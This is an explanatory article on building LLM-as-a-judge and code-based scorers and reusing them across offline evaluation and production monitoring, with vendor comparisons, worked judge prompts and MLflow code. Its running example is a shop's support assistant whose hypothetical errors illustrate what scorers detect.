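# Using the same scorers for LLM applications in development and in production: accuracy, safety and bias

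## What scorers are and where they run

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, commonly a customer-support chatbot. It includes the model, the prompts that instruct it, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the code that connects these parts.

Conventional software tests can only partly show whether an LLM application gives good answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists some of the reasons. The same prompt can produce slightly different outputs on different runs, two differently worded answers can both be right, and users' expectations often depend on context and are hard to formalize. Teams therefore grade the outputs, and programs do most of the grading because nobody can read thousands of conversations a day. A team can run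 the same grading program on a test set before a release and on real customers' conversations afterwards. Vendors and practitioners disagree about whether teams should use the same program for both.

### One question about a pair of headphones

Suppose an online shop accepts most returns within 30 days of delivery, but electronics only within 14. A customer asks the shop's support assistant whether they can return headphones that arrived 20 days ago. The assistant looks up the order, searches the help pages, finds the general returns page and replies that the customer has ten days left. The reply is polite and consistent with that page, but it is wrong because the search missed the page on electronics.

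The application stores a trace of this interaction, which records the customer's question, the retrieved page, the order lookup and the reply. Definitions of a trace vary. *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, defines it as everything from the first query to the final response, even if the user sends several messages. LangChain, which makes the evaluation platform LangSmith, separates a "run" (one execution) from a "thread" (a whole conversation). Here, a trace covers one interaction.

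To grade the trace, the team first needs a criterion, a written statement of what counts as a good or bad output. One criterion for the shop is that the reply must give the return window for the item the customer bought. A scorer is a program that applies a criterion to a trace and returns a score, a label or a pass/fail verdict. The *Scorers* page in the documentation for Databricks, a large data platform, describes the sequence. The application produces a trace, and the platform passes it to the scorer and attaches the resulting feedback to the trace, often with a written reason.

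Some scorers are a few lines of code, such as a check that the reply contains a link to a returns page. Code works poorly for criteria that depend on meaning, since a reply can state a return window in dozens of ways. For those criteria, teams often use a judge, which is a scorer that gives a language model a prompt and the criterion and uses the model's verdict. Evaluation platforms supply built-in scorers, and teams write custom scorers for their own applications.

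A judge that receives only the question and the reply about the headphones cannot check the reply against the 14-day rule. The most direct way to supply the rule is with a reference answer, a known correct answer or list of required facts that the team stores with a test case. For the headphones, it might be "electronics, 14 days, return no longer possible".

Teams mostly use reference answers in offline evaluation, where they run the application on a chosen test set, usually before release, and score the outputs. In production monitoring, they score live traffic, or a sample of it, after release. Live traces arrive without reference answers because nobody has yet written the right reply to a question a customer has just asked. Production monitoring can also supply new cases for offline evaluation. Langfuse's *Core Concepts*, from another evaluation platform, gives the example of a support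 chatbot that answers a French question in English. The team notices this in live traffic, adds the question to its test set and checks the next version against it.

A guardrail is a check that runs before the user sees a response and can block or change it, whereas neither kind of scoring normally stops a bad reply from reaching the user. A guardrail at the shop might hold back any reply that contains another customer's address. Because the user is waiting, a guardrail typically has a few milliseconds to run, according to hamel.dev. Guardrails are therefore usually fixed rules or small classifiers, since most judges are too slow.

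### From word overlap to judges on live traffic

Automatic scoring of text is older than LLMs. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed grading a machine translation by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in human translations of the same text. The metric counts matching runs of one to four words, takes a geometric mean of the four proportions, and marks down output that is too short. It also caps the credit for repetition, so a translation that reads "the" seven times scores two sevenths on single words instead of full marks. BLEU ranked two human translators and three machine systems in the same order as human judges did, but the paper warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgment. Conversation is harder to score because many different replies can all be good. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues,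 2016) found that metrics borrowed from translation correlated very weakly with human judgments of replies on Twitter, and not at all in technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system. In the shop's example, "you have 30 days" and "you have 14 days" share nearly all their words, so these metrics could give a wrong answer a high score.

Language models offered a way around this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Platforms soon offered tools for applications already in use. *LangSmith* (Gola, 2024) announced production monitoring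 for LangChain's platform in April 2024. Langfuse's ready-made judges scored only production traces and had no access to a test case's expected output until a November release, which Langfuse (2024) described as bringing them to test sets. In August 2026 the company separated how to score from what to score, so users can now run one evaluator (its word for a scorer) under several rules, each of which selects different live data (Langfuse, 2026).

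### Counting a scorer's mistakes

A scorer can miss a bad reply or flag a good one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose people at the shop read 110 replies and find 10 that give the wrong return window. A scorer then grades the same replies. The counts below use figures from hamel.dev's explanation of this idea.

| | Scorer flags the reply | Scorer passes the reply | Total |
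|---|---|---|---|
| People find it wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| People find it right | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 13 | 97 | 110 |

Here a "positive" is a wrong reply. Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the scorer flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of right replies that it passes, 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are wrong, 8 out of 13, or about 62%. (Some authors count a good reply as the positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity, so it is worth checking before comparing two sets of figures.)

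Precision depends on how common the errors are. Suppose that in live traffic only 10 replies in 1,010 are wrong, and that the scorer keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. It catches 8 of the wrong replies but also flags 50 of the 1,000 good ones, so precision falls to 8 out of 58, about 14%. The scorer also overstates the error rate by more than it did on the test set. It flags 5.7% of live replies when 1% are wrong, whereas it flagged 11.8% of test replies when 9.1% were wrong.

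This is one reason to judge a scorer's validity for a particular purpose. Scorer validity is how well a score measures the quality it is said to measure, for the use people make of it. A reviewer who must read 58 replies to find 8 bad ones may think the scorer is poor, but a colleague who only wants to know which of two prompts makes more mistakes could still find it useful.

### Six things that "identical evaluation" could mean

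Suppose the shop's team writes a judge for the return-window criterion, runs it on the test set, and then turns it on for live traffic. Reusing the scorer keeps the criterion and the scorer's code or prompt the same in both places. The judge model stays the same only if the team has named an exact version. The evaluation also depends on the information the scorer receives, the pass threshold and the mix of cases, and most of these can still differ.

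Different scorers can implement the same criterion. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) separates a criterion, written in plain language, from the "assertions" that implement it, which may be code or judge prompts. The paper's tool, EvalGen, generates several candidate assertions for each criterion and keeps those that best match a person's grades. Two teams could therefore agree on what makes a good answer about returns and still get different scores, because one searches for the string "14 days" and the other uses a model as the judge. Reusing the same scorer removes this difference, at least until someone edits one of the copies. On Databricks, updating a registered scorer creates a new copy and leaves the original unchanged. This protects production from accidental edits, but it also means that someone has to deploy an improved prompt before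 it is used on live traffic.

The judge model is easier to overlook. According to Microsoft's documentation of the same scorers for its cloud customers, each judge uses a model hosted by Databricks unless the team names another, and Databricks keeps working on the quality of its judges. The same line of code may therefore call a different model a few months later. Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge model to shift scores for single answers more than choices between two answers, and most monitoring uses single-answer scores. Scorer drift is a change over time in what a score means, whether from a new judge model, an edited prompt or different traffic.

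A scorer may also receive different information in production than in development. Scorers registered for production monitoring on Databricks receive no reference answers, and the company advises writing any shared scorer so that it works without them. In the headphones case, this can reverse the verdict even though the prompt and model stay the same. Offline, the judge compares the reply with "14 days" and fails it. On the live trace, the only evidence left may be the general returns page, which the reply matches, so the judge passes it. Langfuse also lets users change, for each rule, which parts of a trace fill the blanks in a judge's prompt, so two live deployments of the same judge can differ as well.

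"Threshold" can mean the score a single case needs to pass or the share of cases that must pass. If the scorer's own code converts a number into pass or fail, the same cut-off applies wherever the scorer runs. The team sets the required pass rate outside the scorer. It might release a new version when 95% of test cases pass, but set an alert only for when the live pass rate drops below 90%. In Langfuse, users set alerts separately, and alerts on numeric and true/false scores use a one-day average by default.

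The two settings probably differ most in their mix of cases. A test set for routine use before releases is small and deliberately uneven, and hamel.dev recommends filling it with core features, past bugs and known edge cases. Live traffic contains whatever customers ask, and the team then samples it. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* suggests scoring every trace for safety but only 5 to 20% of traces with expensive judges, and shows how to restrict a scorer to traces that completed successfully. On LangChain's platform, users also choose sampling rates and filters for each project or dataset rather than for the scorer. Because the cases differ, an assistant can pass 85% of a hard test set and 97% of ordinary traffic without having improved.

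Sources disagree on how much of this should match. Databricks and Microsoft recommend using the same scorers in development and production to keep evaluation consistent. Husain and Shankar, on hamel.dev, prefer different checks, with mostly cheap, deterministic tests on a small curated set before release and, on sampled live traffic, more use of judges that need no reference answer. Shankar and colleagues found that people revise their criteria as they grade outputs, which they call criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing what the application produces. Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a team should release a change on offline scores alone only if, across comparable past changes, gains in those scores predicted gains for users, such as problems that stayed solved for seven days.

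## How built-in and custom scorers are made

The shop's team can write a check in code, enable a judge that a platform supplies, or write its own judge prompt. All three kinds of scorer evaluate the trace, but they differ in who writes the criterion and what result they return.

On Databricks, a code-based scorer is a Python function. Microsoft's *Create custom code-based scorers* lists four possible inputs: the request to the application, the response, the stored expectations (such as a reference answer) and the full trace with its tool calls and timings. The function returns a number, a true/false value, "yes" or "no", or a longer record with a written reason. One example finds the model call in the trace and returns "no" if the call took more than five seconds. If the function crashes on a trace, the platform records the error and leaves the score empty. A pass rate that leaves out empty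 scores can hide a whole batch of replies that the function failed to score.

Langfuse's *Writing good evaluators* recommends scoring with code when a stored answer or the state of the system can settle the question. Its example is a support agent that announces a $200 refund when no refund exists. A judge that reads only the transcript may well pass the reply, but a query to the refunds table would show that the refund is missing.

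A team can use a built-in judge without writing a prompt. According to Microsoft's *Use predefined LLM scorers*, the scorer extracts the fields it needs from the trace, sends them to a language model with a ready-made prompt, and returns "yes" or "no" with a rationale. This only works if the trace has the structure the scorer requires. Databricks also has a guidelines judge, which combines the vendor's prompt with rules the team writes in plain language. For a fully custom judge, the team writes the whole prompt and chooses which labels or numbers the judge can return.

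### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt usually starts with what the application does and any facts the judge needs, followed by the criterion. Langfuse's test is whether a new colleague could read the prompt and reach the same verdicts as its author. "Is this a good answer?" would fail that test. "The reply gives the return window for the item the customer bought; ignore tone" is much better, partly because it specifies what to ignore.

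The judge prompt then has blanks for the evidence, which the platform fills from the trace or the test case. Mistakes in this part of the prompt are easy to miss because the judge still returns a verdict. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a page of judge prompts from Amazon's Bedrock service, includes one for scoring correctness without a reference answer. The prompt's instructions are to compare the response with a reference response, but the template contains only the question and the response. The judge can therefore rely only on what it learned in training.

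Some judge prompts contain graded examples. *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, from Microsoft's evaluation library for .NET programmers, gives two for each of its five scores. Langfuse suggests starting with none, since examples make every call longer, and adding two to four if the judge isn't accurate enough.

Vendors mostly prompt the model to give its reasoning before its verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so it can't base a verdict on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Langfuse reports that putting the reasoning first improves accuracy, but gives no figure.

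The last part specifies the output format so that code can read the result. Several of AWS's prompts require JSON or XML, and a separate mapping turns labels into numbers ("partially correct" becomes 1 on a scale from 0 to 2). Langfuse recommends allowing "unknown" as an answer, because a judge without the necessary evidence would otherwise have to guess.

### A judge for the refund rule

Suppose the shop adds a rule against promising a refund before the order is checked. A first version of the judge might read as follows.

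```
The assistant answers questions about orders and returns for an
online shop. It can look up an order with the tool get_order.

The criterion is that the reply must not promise a refund unless `get_order` has already returned this customer's order. A promise is any statement that the customer will get money back or has already received it. Describing the general policy or saying that a refund depends on a check is not a promise. The criterion does not cover tone or whether the return window is right.

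Fails: no lookup, "We'll refund you today."
Passes: no lookup, "If the order qualifies, we can refund it."

Conversation so far: {conversation}
Tool calls and results, in order: {tool_calls}
Reply to grade: {reply}

In one or two sentences, say whether a lookup succeeded and whether
the reply contains a promise. On the next line, write pass, fail or
unknown. Write unknown if the list of tool calls is missing.
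```

A customer writes that a new kettle doesn't work and asks for a refund. The table shows two possible replies and the output a judge should give for each if it follows the prompt.

| Tool calls | Reply | Judge's reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_order: kettle, delivered six days ago | "Your kettle arrived six days ago, so we'll refund it when you send it back." | The reply promises a refund, but the lookup had already returned the order. | pass |
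| Help-page search only | "Sorry about that! You'll have your money back by Friday." | The reply promises a refund and no lookup took place. | fail |

To write the prompt, the team has to settle questions that the one-line rule left open. This team treats "We usually refund faulty items" as general policy, though another shop might treat it as a promise. The lookup may also have happened two messages earlier. Each trace covers only one interaction, so the team has to give the judge the earlier tool calls as well, or the judge will fail good replies.

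A few lines of code can check part of the rule. If get_order returned the right order before the reply, the code passes the reply. Only the remaining replies need a language model judge to decide whether they contain a promise. This costs less and prevents the judge from making mistakes about the order lookup.

The reply about the headphones passes this judge because the assistant looked up the order. The team needs a separate judge to catch the wrong return window. When the team edits either judge's prompt, it can run the new version on stored traces without calling the assistant again. Microsoft's *Develop code-based scorers* describes this workflow for code checks.

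### Pass/fail or a scale

Much of the recent evidence on judge design comes from *Evaluating AI Agents* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who posts as kaiqi. The study tested four of Microsoft's built-in judges on 600 synthetic conversations, mostly about places, distances and weather. The judges ran on five models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer models may behave differently. Seven people also graded responses for comparison.

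People agreed with each other on 60–70% of scores on a 1-to-5 scale and on 89–93% of pass/fail verdicts. The models also agreed more often on pass/fail when they scored whether the agent had understood and met the user's request, at 75.6% compared with 58.7% on the scale. Some of this gain comes simply from having fewer options. If the pass mark is 3, two graders who give a 3 and a 5 disagree on the scale but agree on the verdict. Graders who picked at random would agree half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

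A pass/fail verdict can still be unstable near the cut-off. kaiqi ran one scorer 100 times on the same input, with settings meant to remove randomness, and GPT-4.1 gave a score of 3 in 40 runs and 4 in the other 60. The response would pass every run if the pass mark were 3, but fail 40% of runs if it were 4.

Langfuse prefers pass/fail because a team can count how many failures the judge catches and how many good replies it passes. A team can't count errors this way when the question is whether a 7 should have been a 6. For events with more than two outcomes, Langfuse suggests named categories such as "resolved", "abandoned" and "handed off". A scale can record how bad a reply is, which may help compare two versions that both mostly pass, but it adds little for a rule like the shop's refund rule, which a reply usually either follows or breaks.

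### How much to put in one call

Langfuse warns against using a single judge to rate accuracy, tone and completeness together, since the score won't show what to fix. The headphones reply was polite and complete but wrong, and an overall 4 out of 5 would hide the error. But the documentation for MLflow, the open-source toolkit behind Databricks' scorers, gives combining several aspects in one judge as a reason to write a custom one (*Built-in LLM Judges*). Neither source measures the difference between combined and separate judges.

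The obvious reason to combine criteria in one judge is cost. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* puts a typical assessment at one to ten cents. At that price, running five separate judges on 10,000 replies a day would cost $500 to $5,000 daily. Scoring only a sample of replies or replacing some judges with code also reduces the cost.

A judge can also compare two responses to the same question. This is useful for choosing between two prompts before release, provided the team runs each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often changed its verdict when they swapped the order of similar answers. Comparison is awkward to use on live traffic, which normally has only one response per question. It also produces a winner when both responses are bad.

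A judge that scores a single reply often needs the earlier conversation too. In an example from kaiqi, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Paris and then whether it will be sunny "there". A judge that receives only the second question may mark a correct reply about Paris as irrelevant. MLflow has separate judges for whole conversations, including one that detects user frustration and one that checks whether the assistant has forgotten information. These judges are still experimental, and they require the application to record which traces belong to the same session.

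A judge that scores a whole trace can grade the wrong part of it. When the trace comes from an application with several agents, a Langfuse judge reads the first thread by default. In Langfuse's trip-planning example, that thread is a guardrail's check of the request, so the judge would grade the guardrail instead of the travel advice until someone changed the setting.

### Large and small judges

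A larger model isn't always the better judge. When kaiqi ran the same input 100 times through each of five models, the small GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent, giving the same score in 90 runs. But this was only one input, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025) is a broader comparison, although Snowflake was testing its own product. It used about 11,000 labeled examples to test whether judges could tell if a source supported a claim. GPT-4o, with prompts from Snowflake's open-source TruLens project, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.81. A small model (seven billion parameters) trained specifically to check claims reached 0.78, but was slightly ahead on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, at 0.55 against 0.54.

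A small general-purpose model may score poorly with a long prompt. Microsoft tuned the .NET groundedness prompt on GPT-4o and warns in the code comments that results can be especially poor with smaller or local models.

Revising the scorer can also make a large difference. In the second version of Microsoft's judge for user requests, agreement with people rose from 66.0% to 75.7%. Precision rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, but sensitivity fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. kaiqi calls this an improvement but doesn't define a positive. If a positive is a bad response, the new version misses 38% of bad responses, up from 17%, and the shop might prefer the old one.

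### Built-in scorers on four platforms

The names of built-in scorers are a poor guide to what they measure. The table compares accuracy, safety and bias scorers in MLflow, Microsoft Foundry (a platform for building AI applications), Weave (an evaluation toolkit from Weights & Biases, or W&B) and Amazon Bedrock. The Foundry accuracy entries come from Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, which covers applications that answer from retrieved documents.

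| Platform | Accuracy | Safety | Bias | What the vendor publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Correctness: does the response support the expected facts? Yes/no | Safety: harmful or toxic content, yes/no | No separate scorer | Open prompts, but Databricks runs its own judges by default |
| Microsoft Foundry | Relevance: accuracy, completeness and relevance, 1–5. Response Completeness: coverage of a reference answer, 1–5 | Separate scorers for violence, sexual content and self-harm, severity 0–7 | Hate and unfairness, severity 0–7 | Definitions of each severity level; Microsoft hosts the safety models |
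| W&B Weave | Hallucination: does the output conflict with or go beyond the context? Similarity to a reference text | Toxicity: five categories, 0–3 each | Bias: race and origin, gender and sexuality | Editable judge prompts; weights of the small local models |
| AWS Bedrock | Correctness: correct, partially correct or incorrect | Harmfulness, yes/no | Stereotyping, yes/no | Full prompts and score mappings |

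Langfuse takes another approach and supplies judge templates that users copy and edit.

"Correctness" means at least two things. In MLflow, a response is correct if it supports the expected facts, and according to MLflow's source code, it may contain other information too. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that the headphones are past the 14-day limit, but invents a $20 voucher as compensation. The reply passes because it contains all the expected facts. The *Correctness* scorer in Arize, another evaluation platform, uses no reference answer. It grades whether the response is accurate, complete and logically consistent, and an incomplete one fails. Arize recommends it for general knowledge, so it would be a poor choice for questions about one shop's returns policy.

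The definition of "relevance" also varies. MLflow's scorer checks whether the response addresses the user's question, while AWS's scorer rates how much of the response addresses it. Foundry's definition includes accuracy and completeness, although its scorer receives only the question and the response. Snowflake says that its relevance score ignores correctness, so a wrong answer can receive full marks. But the judge prompt in the same article says to give 0 to a response that is confidently false, so a team that read only the description would misunderstand the scores.

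A scorer's definition can change with its input. The .NET groundedness scorer uses a different scale when it receives the user's question. A response that contradicts the source gets a 2 without the question, while an attempted answer that contains incorrect information gets a 3 with it. Two scorers can also rate the same response in opposite ways. Under Snowflake's prompts, "I don't know" gets the top score for groundedness and the bottom score for relevance.

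The safety scorers differ in what input they receive and what they count as harmful. MLflow's receives only the response text. AWS's also receives the user's message, and counts a response as harmful if it repeats harmful material from that message. If a customer sends an abusive complaint and the assistant quotes it in a ticket summary, the summary should be marked harmful under AWS's prompt. Whether a high score is good or bad can also vary within a platform. In Foundry, the default threshold is 3 for both quality and safety scores, but a 4 passes for relevance and fails for violence.

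Bias scorers differ mainly in which groups they cover. Weave's bias scorer leaves out religion and disability, which its toxicity scorer includes. Microsoft lists many more characteristics, and it rates a response that infers someone's social group without evidence as medium severity, which fails by default. AWS's stereotyping prompt has the judge flag even a response that states a stereotype and then rejects it. A shop could therefore get a different bias rate from the same conversations by changing platforms.

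A team can read a published prompt to find such differences before relying on the scores. But the published prompt may not be the one that runs. MLflow uses its published prompts only when the team works outside Databricks, where the default model is GPT-4.1 mini, or names its own model.

Evidence that the scorers work is patchier. AWS publishes its prompts but no figures on how well the scores agree with human judgments. W&B links to separate reports on the training and evaluation of its local models. kaiqi's study covered four quality scorers for agents, but no safety or bias scorers. Snowflake published tests against labeled data, but some were easy. For its relevance test, it created wrong answers by shuffling answers between unrelated questions. The judge almost never accepted a shuffled answer, but it still rejected about a third of the genuine answers.

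### Whether to begin with built-in scorers

MLflow advises teams to start with built-in judges and write custom ones for criteria specific to their application. A new team has no labeled examples and may not yet know what goes wrong, but it can run a built-in scorer the same afternoon. Arize describes its correctness scorer as a quick "gut-check" for a wide range of problems. Microsoft recommends adding safety scorers to every application, which is sensible because threats and slurs are unacceptable at almost any business and few teams could collect enough examples to build their own detector.

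Practitioners object that an application can get good generic scores while failing at its job. For example, the reply that promises the kettle customer their money by Friday addresses the question, is polite, and contains nothing violent or prejudiced. It may even count as grounded if the help page says that refunds take less than a week. The assistant could therefore score well on every built-in scorer while promising refunds on orders it has never looked up.

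Langfuse's guide starts instead from failures people found by reading traces. The team picks one kind of failure and checks whether code can detect it. If not, they label 10 to 20 real cases before writing a judge. The guide's example prompt comes from Hamel Husain's review of an apartment-leasing assistant, where the most common failure was invented appointment details. A general accuracy scorer might have caught some of these, but it wouldn't have accounted for the fact that the assistant had no calendar and so had no real tour times to offer.

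MLflow tells users they will need custom judges at some point, and Arize "highly" recommends adapting its prompt, so the two sides disagree mainly about what a team should do first. For safety, starting with a built-in scorer seems right. For accuracy, the shop would probably learn more from spending an afternoon reading 50 conversations than from scoring them all for relevance, because the rules its assistant breaks are specific to the shop.

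## The case for using the same scorers in development and production

Once the shop has a judge that catches wrong return windows on its test set, Databricks recommends using the same judge to check live conversations. In September 2025, its MLflow documentation called this principle "write once, use everywhere". A team develops a scorer on its own test data, then deploys what Databricks called the "exact same logic" to production.

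As of July 2025, only predefined scorers could run on live traffic, according to Microsoft's *Production quality monitoring (running scorers automatically)*, and a team that wanted to run its own had to contact Databricks. The August 2026 version of Databricks' *Scorers and LLM judges* no longer includes the slogan but still gives the same advice. Damji, a developer advocate at Databricks, puts it more strongly in *Structuring AI Evaluation and Observability with MLflow*, writing that production monitoring "isn't a separate system" because the judges that ran offline keep running on live traces.

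Other platforms take a similar approach. Qiao and Talbot (2026) advise, "Build an evaluator once, apply it everywhere," in *Reusable Evaluators and Evaluator Templates in LangSmith*, LangChain's announcement of shared evaluators. Braintrust, another evaluation platform, lets teams run the same scorers on test cases and production traces, and Langfuse lets them use one evaluator for live traffic, stored traces and prompt experiments. All these companies sell products that cover both stages, so they have a commercial reason to recommend sharing scorers. The advice may still be right, but none of these manuals and announcements gives figures on whether teams that share scorers find more mistakes.

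### What a team gains

Suppose 92% of the shop's replies pass before a release and 84% pass in the first week after it. If different scorers produced the two figures, the drop may only mean that the production scorer is stricter. With a single scorer, the team can mostly set that explanation aside and look for the cause in the assistant, the traffic and the information the scorer received.

A shared scorer also makes it easier to turn a live failure into a test. Weights & Biases' *Ship AI with confidence* suggests adding low-scoring live traces to the evaluation dataset, and LangChain treats failed production runs as candidates for new test cases. If the judge fails the headphones reply on live traffic, the shop can add the question to its test set, fix the search and check that the same judge passes the new reply. If the offline scorer used a different rule, the team might fix something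 other than the problem it found. But this method only collects failures the judge can detect. If the judge accepts any return window that a help page supports, the headphones reply will pass on live traffic and never reach the test set.

Checking a judge against human verdicts is slow, and a team that uses the same judge in development and production has less checking to do. In Damji's account, experts find a problem in the prototype, the developers fix it and build a judge to test the fix, and the same judge later checks for the problem in production. The results of validating the judge in development apply only partly to production. Precision falls if errors are rarer on live traffic, as in the earlier example, and sensitivity may change if customers ask questions unlike those in the test set. The shop would still need to label some live replies, though it could reuse its labeling instructions.

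The last argument is that two copies of a rubric can diverge. If someone adds an exception for gifts to the live copy but forgets the offline one, the same reply can pass in one place and fail in the other. Qiao and Talbot's remedy is a single shared evaluator, so that an improvement to its prompt takes effect everywhere at once. The drawback is that the live pass rate can jump on a day when nobody changed the assistant.

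### From test set to live traffic in MLflow

Moving a judge from the test set to live traffic on Databricks takes a few lines of code. The sketch below uses a simplified judge for the return window. Its prompt contains the shop's rule, so it doesn't need a reference answer.

```python
from typing import Literal
import mlflow
from mlflow.genai.judges import make_judge
from mlflow.genai.scorers import ScorerSamplingConfig

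return_window = make_judge(
    name="return_window",
    instructions=(
        "Customers can return electronics within 14 days of delivery "
        "and other items within 30. Question: {{ inputs }} "
        "Reply: {{ outputs }} Answer 'yes' if the reply gives the right "
        "return window for the item, otherwise 'no'."
    ),
    feedback_value_type=Literal["yes", "no"],
    model="databricks:/databricks-gpt-5-mini",
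)

# Before release: run the assistant on the test set and score it
mlflow.genai.evaluate(
    data=test_set, predict_fn=assistant, scorers=[return_window]
)

# After release: score a tenth of live traces
live = return_window.register(name="return_window")
live = live.start(sampling_config=ScorerSamplingConfig(sample_rate=0.1))

# Later: score a fifth
live = live.update(sampling_config=ScorerSamplingConfig(sample_rate=0.2))
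```

`evaluate` sends each test question to the assistant, records a trace of the reply and runs the judge on it. `register` saves the judge on the server as part of an experiment, which is where MLflow keeps an application's traces and results. Registration does not affect live traffic yet, because MLflow registers a Databricks scorer with a sampling rate of zero.

The call to `start` raises the sampling rate. A monitoring job, which runs separately from the assistant, then runs the judge on a tenth of the incoming traces and attaches each verdict to its trace. Databricks tells users to allow 15 to 20 minutes for the first results and limits each experiment to 20 scorers.

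The `update` call changes only the sampling rate and the filter that selects traces. It returns a new copy of the scorer, and the old copy in the developer's notebook still shows the old rate while the server uses the new one. To change the prompt, the team defines and registers a new judge. On Databricks, its name must be unique within the experiment. The team can also run the new judge on older traces. According to Databricks, this "backfill" covers the last seven days unless the team gives dates.

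### Where the same scorer stops working the same way

A scorer that depends on a reference answer can't run unchanged on live traffic. Among the judges in Microsoft Azure's *Use built-in LLM judges*, Correctness and RetrievalSufficiency, which checks whether the search found enough to answer the question, need a reference answer, while the judges for relevance, groundedness, safety and written guidelines don't. A shared scorer therefore has to handle a missing answer. One of Microsoft Azure's *Code-based scorer examples* looks for expected keywords in the reply and returns "yes" if the test case lists none. That is reasonable for a test case with no required words, but live traffic comes with no keyword lists, so every reply would pass. Returning an empty score is safer, provided the team also reports how many replies have no score.

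Custom code that works in development can fail in production. For production monitoring, Databricks saves the text of the function and runs it on another machine, without anything the developer defined outside the function. For example, a check that reads the shop's return windows from a table loaded at the top of the notebook will work on the test set and fail on live traffic. Databricks therefore tells developers to put imports inside the function, and Databricks' *Code-based scorers* adds that they must define and register the function in a Databricks notebook. The open-source version of MLflow is more restrictive, according to MLflow's *Automatic Evaluation*.

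| Scorer | Test set | Live traffic on Databricks | Live traffic in open-source MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, built-in or custom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Function marked `@scorer` | Yes | Yes, if registered from a notebook | Only in an experimental setup without network access |
| Class-based scorer, which can keep data between calls | Yes | No | No |

Without network access, a function can't query the refunds table to see whether a promised refund exists, so a shop on open-source MLflow might have to run that check outside the monitoring service.

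Differences in trace format are harder to notice. In the July 2025 example from Microsoft, a developer runs a set of scorers on up to ten production traces before turning on monitoring. Two scorers for retrieved documents return nothing because they don't work with those traces, and Microsoft advises leaving them off. Databricks expects fewer problems if the team ran the actual production application during offline evaluation. When developers run evaluators from their own code, Datadog, a software-monitoring company, builds the evaluator's input automatically in experiments but leaves developers to assemble it in production. *Set up production evaluations with ease* (Wochinger, 2026) describes Langfuse's newer setup screen, which lets users test an evaluator on real data first.

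Sometimes the same scorer grades different things in development and production. In MLflow's code from November 2026, a developer can set a scorer to grade one part of a long session, such as an episode. Live scoring doesn't support that setting yet, so the scorer grades the whole session there and MLflow logs a warning. A shop that tested its scorer on single return requests could end up using it in production to grade an hour of conversation about three different orders.

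The judge model can also change while the scorer's code stays the same, as with Databricks' default judges. Naming a model, as the sketch does, may not prevent this, because "databricks-gpt-5-mini" identifies the model family but includes no date or more specific version number. In open-source MLflow, scorers call the judge model through a named endpoint, so if an administrator points that endpoint at another model, the judge changes for every scorer that uses it.

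### What to record with every score

Two scores with the same scorer name may come from different judges. MLflow's *Registering and Versioning Scorers* gives an example in which version 2 of a judge called "response_quality" has a longer prompt and a different model. Updating a judge doesn't make MLflow re-score old traces, so a chart of "response_quality" over time would mix scores from both versions.

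| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer version | return_window, version 3, with the name of the experiment | Another experiment can have a different version 3 |
| Prompt | The full text, and the MLflow version for a built-in judge | A software upgrade may change a built-in prompt |
| Judge model version | The provider's dated model name | The model behind an endpoint changes |
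| Settings | Randomness setting, length limit, parts of the trace that the judge receives | The same prompt is filled with different evidence |
| Threshold | "Yes" passes, or 4 and above on a five-point scale | A new cut-off looks like a change in the assistant |

In open-source MLflow, registering a judge again under the same name creates a new version. A program that loads the judge by name gets the latest version unless it specifies a number, and MLflow recommends specifying one for regression tests (tests of whether a new release has broken something). MLflow numbers versions separately in each experiment, so if the shop keeps test results in one experiment and live traces in another, "version 3" may be a different prompt in each. MLflow doesn't version code-based scorers, so the shop would have to keep those in its code repository.

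Databricks lags behind MLflow, its own open-source project, in supporting scorer versions, or did until recently. In July 2026, the MLflow code that connects to Databricks rejected any request for a specific scorer version. By November, MLflow had added a label for Databricks scorer versions, which suggests that support is coming. Braintrust versions scorers automatically and stores each live score with the function that produced it, along with the scorer's output and metadata.

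A scorer's version number may still omit details that affect its results. In November 2025, MLflow couldn't version predefined scorers because their prompts were part of the software package. It can now version built-in judges, but the saved record still contains the judge's class name and settings, so a team should also record the package version. MLflow also lets developers define which values count as a pass in local tests, and deliberately leaves that rule out of the saved scorer, so the rule could change without appearing in the version history.

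The missing details are easiest to store next to the score. Databricks' *Code-based scorer reference* describes a source field and a free-form metadata field on each result. One of the Microsoft Azure examples stores the judge model's name in the source field, where a reviewer can see it when opening the trace. The same example sets the randomness to zero and limits the judge's answer to 200 tokens (pieces of words), but it doesn't store either setting or the prompt. All three could be added to the metadata field.

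### Consistent procedure and comparable scores

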